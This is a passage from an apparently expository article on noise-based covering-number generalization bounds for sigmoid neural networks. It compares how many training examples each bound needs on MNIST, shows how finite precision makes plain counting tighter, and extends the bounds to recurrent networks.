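The factor C_i depends on the depth and the layer sizes, and only logarithmically on ε and σ. Since p_{i−1}p_i is the number of weights in layer i, ln N is roughly the number of weights times a logarithm. It does not depend on the size of the weights. Halving σ adds about 0.7 to ln N for each weight in the first layer and about 1.4 for each weight in later layers.

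The method can also be combined with existing bounds. If the first few layers have small weights, a bound based on weight size may give a smaller cover for those layers. Adding noise to their output then allows the sigmoid layers that follow to have weights of any size.

### How many examples each bound needs

Bounds of this type are vacuous for the networks in the MNIST experiment, so Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani compare how many training examples each bound would need to stop being vacuous, a number they call NVAC. They take a trained network and imagine repeating its training set many times, which keeps the training loss fixed as the number of examples grows. NVAC is the number of examples at which the training loss plus the bound first falls to 1. If the training loss is near zero, their approximation of NVAC is 3,600 × ln N, where N is the covering number at a tolerance of 0.1 in the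 ramp loss.

They compare their bound with three from a 1999 textbook by Anthony and Bartlett and one from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017).

| Bound | What ln N mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Noise between layers | the number of weights, times a logarithm that contains 1/σ |
| Lipschitz-based | the number of weights, times the number of outputs, times a logarithm that contains the size of the weights |
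| Pseudo-dimension | the square of the number of weights times the number of neurons |
| Spectral | the product of the layers' squared spectral norms |
| Norm-based | the largest sum of absolute weights into a neuron, raised to a power that grows with the square of the depth |

The pseudo-dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs for which the functions' outputs can fall above or below given thresholds in every possible pattern.

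The noise and pseudo-dimension bounds do not depend on the trained weights, so their formulas give NVAC directly from the network's shape. With a training loss near zero, the values are roughly:

| Hidden layers | Weights | NVAC, noise bound at σ = 0.05 | NVAC, pseudo-dimension bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 250 neurons | 261,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10²² |
| 3 of 250 | 323,500 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10²² |
| 5 of 250 | 448,500 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²³ |
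| 3 of 64 | 59,000 | 7 × 10⁹ | 10²⁰ |
| 3 of 1,500 | 5.7 million | 9 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The Lipschitz-based bound was the second tightest, at around 10¹² for the standard network with three hidden layers of 250. The spectral bound was much looser, and the plot against depth has an axis that runs to 10³³. Fathollah Pour's thesis also plots the norm-based bound, on an axis that reaches 10¹⁴⁷. In the widest network, the product of the weight norms alone contributes a factor of about 10⁹ to the spectral bound and 10⁵³ to the norm-based one.

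In Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani's comparison, bounds based on the size of the weights are looser than bounds based on the number of weights. They find it notable that this holds even in networks with about 3 billion weights, but that count is wrong. The widest network has only about 5.7 million, so the comparison doesn't show what happens in networks with billions of weights.

MNIST has 60,000 training images, and even the best bound in the comparison needs about 700,000 times that many. With 60,000 images, the same formula gives a limit of about 150 on the gap, though the real gap can't exceed 1. Reaching NVAC doesn't make a bound informative, because a limit of 1 on the error rate is worse than random guessing. Lowering that limit to 0.1 would take more than 100 times as many examples.

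The comparison also leaves out bounds that already work at this scale, such as Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bound. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani exclude these bounds because they use a separate calculation to certify a good network after training has found it. In their view, the certificate does not fully explain why training succeeded. A held-out test set has the same limitation, since it gives a tight estimate of the error but doesn't explain it.

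### Why σ = 10⁻²⁴⁰ is enough

For the standard network, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani also lowered σ until their bound was no better than the Lipschitz-based one, which happened at about σ = 10⁻²⁴⁰.

The noise level can be so low because the bound depends on it through ln(1/σ), which is 553 at this level. Lowering σ from 1 to this level adds about 553 to ln N for each weight in the first layer and about 1,105 for each later weight. ln N rises from about 12 million at σ = 0.05 to about 260 million, and NVAC rises from 4 × 10¹⁰ to about 10¹². So weakening the noise by a factor of more than 10²³⁸ multiplies the number of examples needed by only about 20.

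The crossing falls at σ = 10⁻²⁴⁰ partly because the Lipschitz-based bound is for networks with a single output. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani therefore apply it once for each of the ten digits, which counts nearly every weight ten times. If a version of that bound counted each weight once, the crossing would move to roughly σ = 10⁻¹⁴, which is still extremely weak noise.

Adding noise of around 10⁻²⁴⁰ to weights of ordinary size doesn't change them on a computer. Near 0.1, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart and neighboring 64-bit numbers about 10⁻¹⁷ apart, so adding 10⁻²⁴⁰ to 0.1 gives 0.1 again. In 32-bit arithmetic, 10⁻²⁴⁰ itself rounds to zero. In exact arithmetic the noise would change the network's output slightly, but by far less than the rounding errors already present. For practical purposes, the bound for the noisy network is therefore also a bound for the ordinary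 one.

But finite precision also allows a much simpler bound. With 323,500 weights of 32 bits each, there are at most 2^(32 × 323,500) different networks of this shape, so ln N is at most 7.2 million. This list contains every network exactly, so the bound needs no tolerance or ramp loss. The formula for t falls below 1 at about 3.6 million examples, around 12,000 times fewer than the noise bound needs. The two values of ln N are not far apart, so most of the difference comes from the constants in the step from covers to gaps. For a network on a real computer, plain counting gives the better guarantee. The noise theorem adds something when the weights can be any real numbers, because there are then infinitely many networks and counting gives no bound.

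### Recurrent networks and long sequences

The approach gives a larger improvement for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a sequence. In *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023) study how many training examples guarantee a result close to the best network in the class, whatever the data distribution. For sigmoid networks with w weights and sequences of length T, this number is at least proportional to wT without noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every neuron's output, it is at most proportional to w ln(T/σ), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Both results use the ramp loss.

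Earlier proofs unrolled the recurrent network into a deep one with T copies of the same block. Because the copies share their weights, one approximation of the block can replace all of them, whereas covering each copy separately would multiply the log of the block's covering number by T. The T replacement errors, measured in total variation distance, can add up, so the cover needs a tolerance T times finer. This adds only about ln T per weight to the log covering number.

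With σ = 0.01, ln(T/σ) is 9.2 for sequences of length 100 and 13.8 for sequences of length 10,000. The upper limit on the number of examples therefore rises by about half, while the lower limit for networks without noise rises a hundredfold.

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani argue that the logarithm is the more realistic description even for networks without noise, because σ can be smaller than the computer's rounding error. Counting bits supports the same conclusion. A class that can label a number of sequences proportional to wT in every possible way needs at least that many bits in its weights, so the bits per weight must grow in proportion to T. Networks with 32-bit weights can't meet this requirement for long sequences, because their ln N is at most about 22w whatever the sequence length.

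Other later work on covering numbers doesn't use noise. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, obtains a smaller covering number by using the fact that different weights can give the same function, for example when the neurons in a hidden layer are reordered. For three layers of 250 neurons, reordering alone would remove only about 3,400 from a value of ln N in the millions. Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality*, use covers for chains of functions, as the noise theorem does, but they control each function by a norm that measures roughly how large the weights of a network with one hidden layer must be to represent it.

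### What undetectable noise can explain

Adding noise of σ = 10⁻²⁴⁰ to a network changes neither its predictions nor its train–test gap, but the theorem's bound is finite with the noise and infinite without it. The noise therefore improves the bound without improving the network, much like the imaginary noise that Wang and Mao use in their bound for ordinary training.

The theorem also helps little in predicting the effect of stronger noise. Raising σ from 0.05 to 0.3 lowers NVAC for the standard network by only about 7%, and the bound on the gap at a fixed number of examples by less than 4%. If noise did narrow the measured gap by more than a quarter in the MNIST sweep, something else would have to explain it, such as the penalty on the network's derivatives.

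In the proof, the noise excludes functions that depend on differences much smaller than σ. The threshold example needs such functions because it separates inputs that are almost identical. There is no sign that ordinary training produces networks that rely on differences of 10⁻²⁴⁰. The theorem thus suggests that the infinite covering numbers come from networks in the class that would not arise in practice, and that a guarantee for the rest need not depend on the size of their weights.

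But Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky point out that an analysis based only on the number of possible labelings must fail when the class of networks can fit every labeling of the training set. Dziugaite and Roy's network memorized random labels and had a train–test gap of about 0.5, so any bound that covers every network of that shape must allow a gap that large at that sample size. The noise bound has the same weakness because it ignores the size of the weights, and so gives the same limit for real and random labels if the shape and the training loss are the same. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* measures the trained weights instead, and its results suggest that training finds more complex networks for harder tasks. Its bound can therefore distinguish real from random labels, although its values on MNIST are much larger than the noise bound's.

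The noise theorem also requires a bounded activation function, because its proof approximates every distribution of a layer's inputs by a mixture of Gaussians whose centres lie in a fixed box. The outputs of a ReLU layer can fall outside any such box. The proof works for the sigmoid and for other bounded activation functions that rise steadily and not too steeply, such as tanh. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani leave the ReLU and dropout to future work. Existing bounds for dropout improve on the conventional ones only when there is substantial noise.
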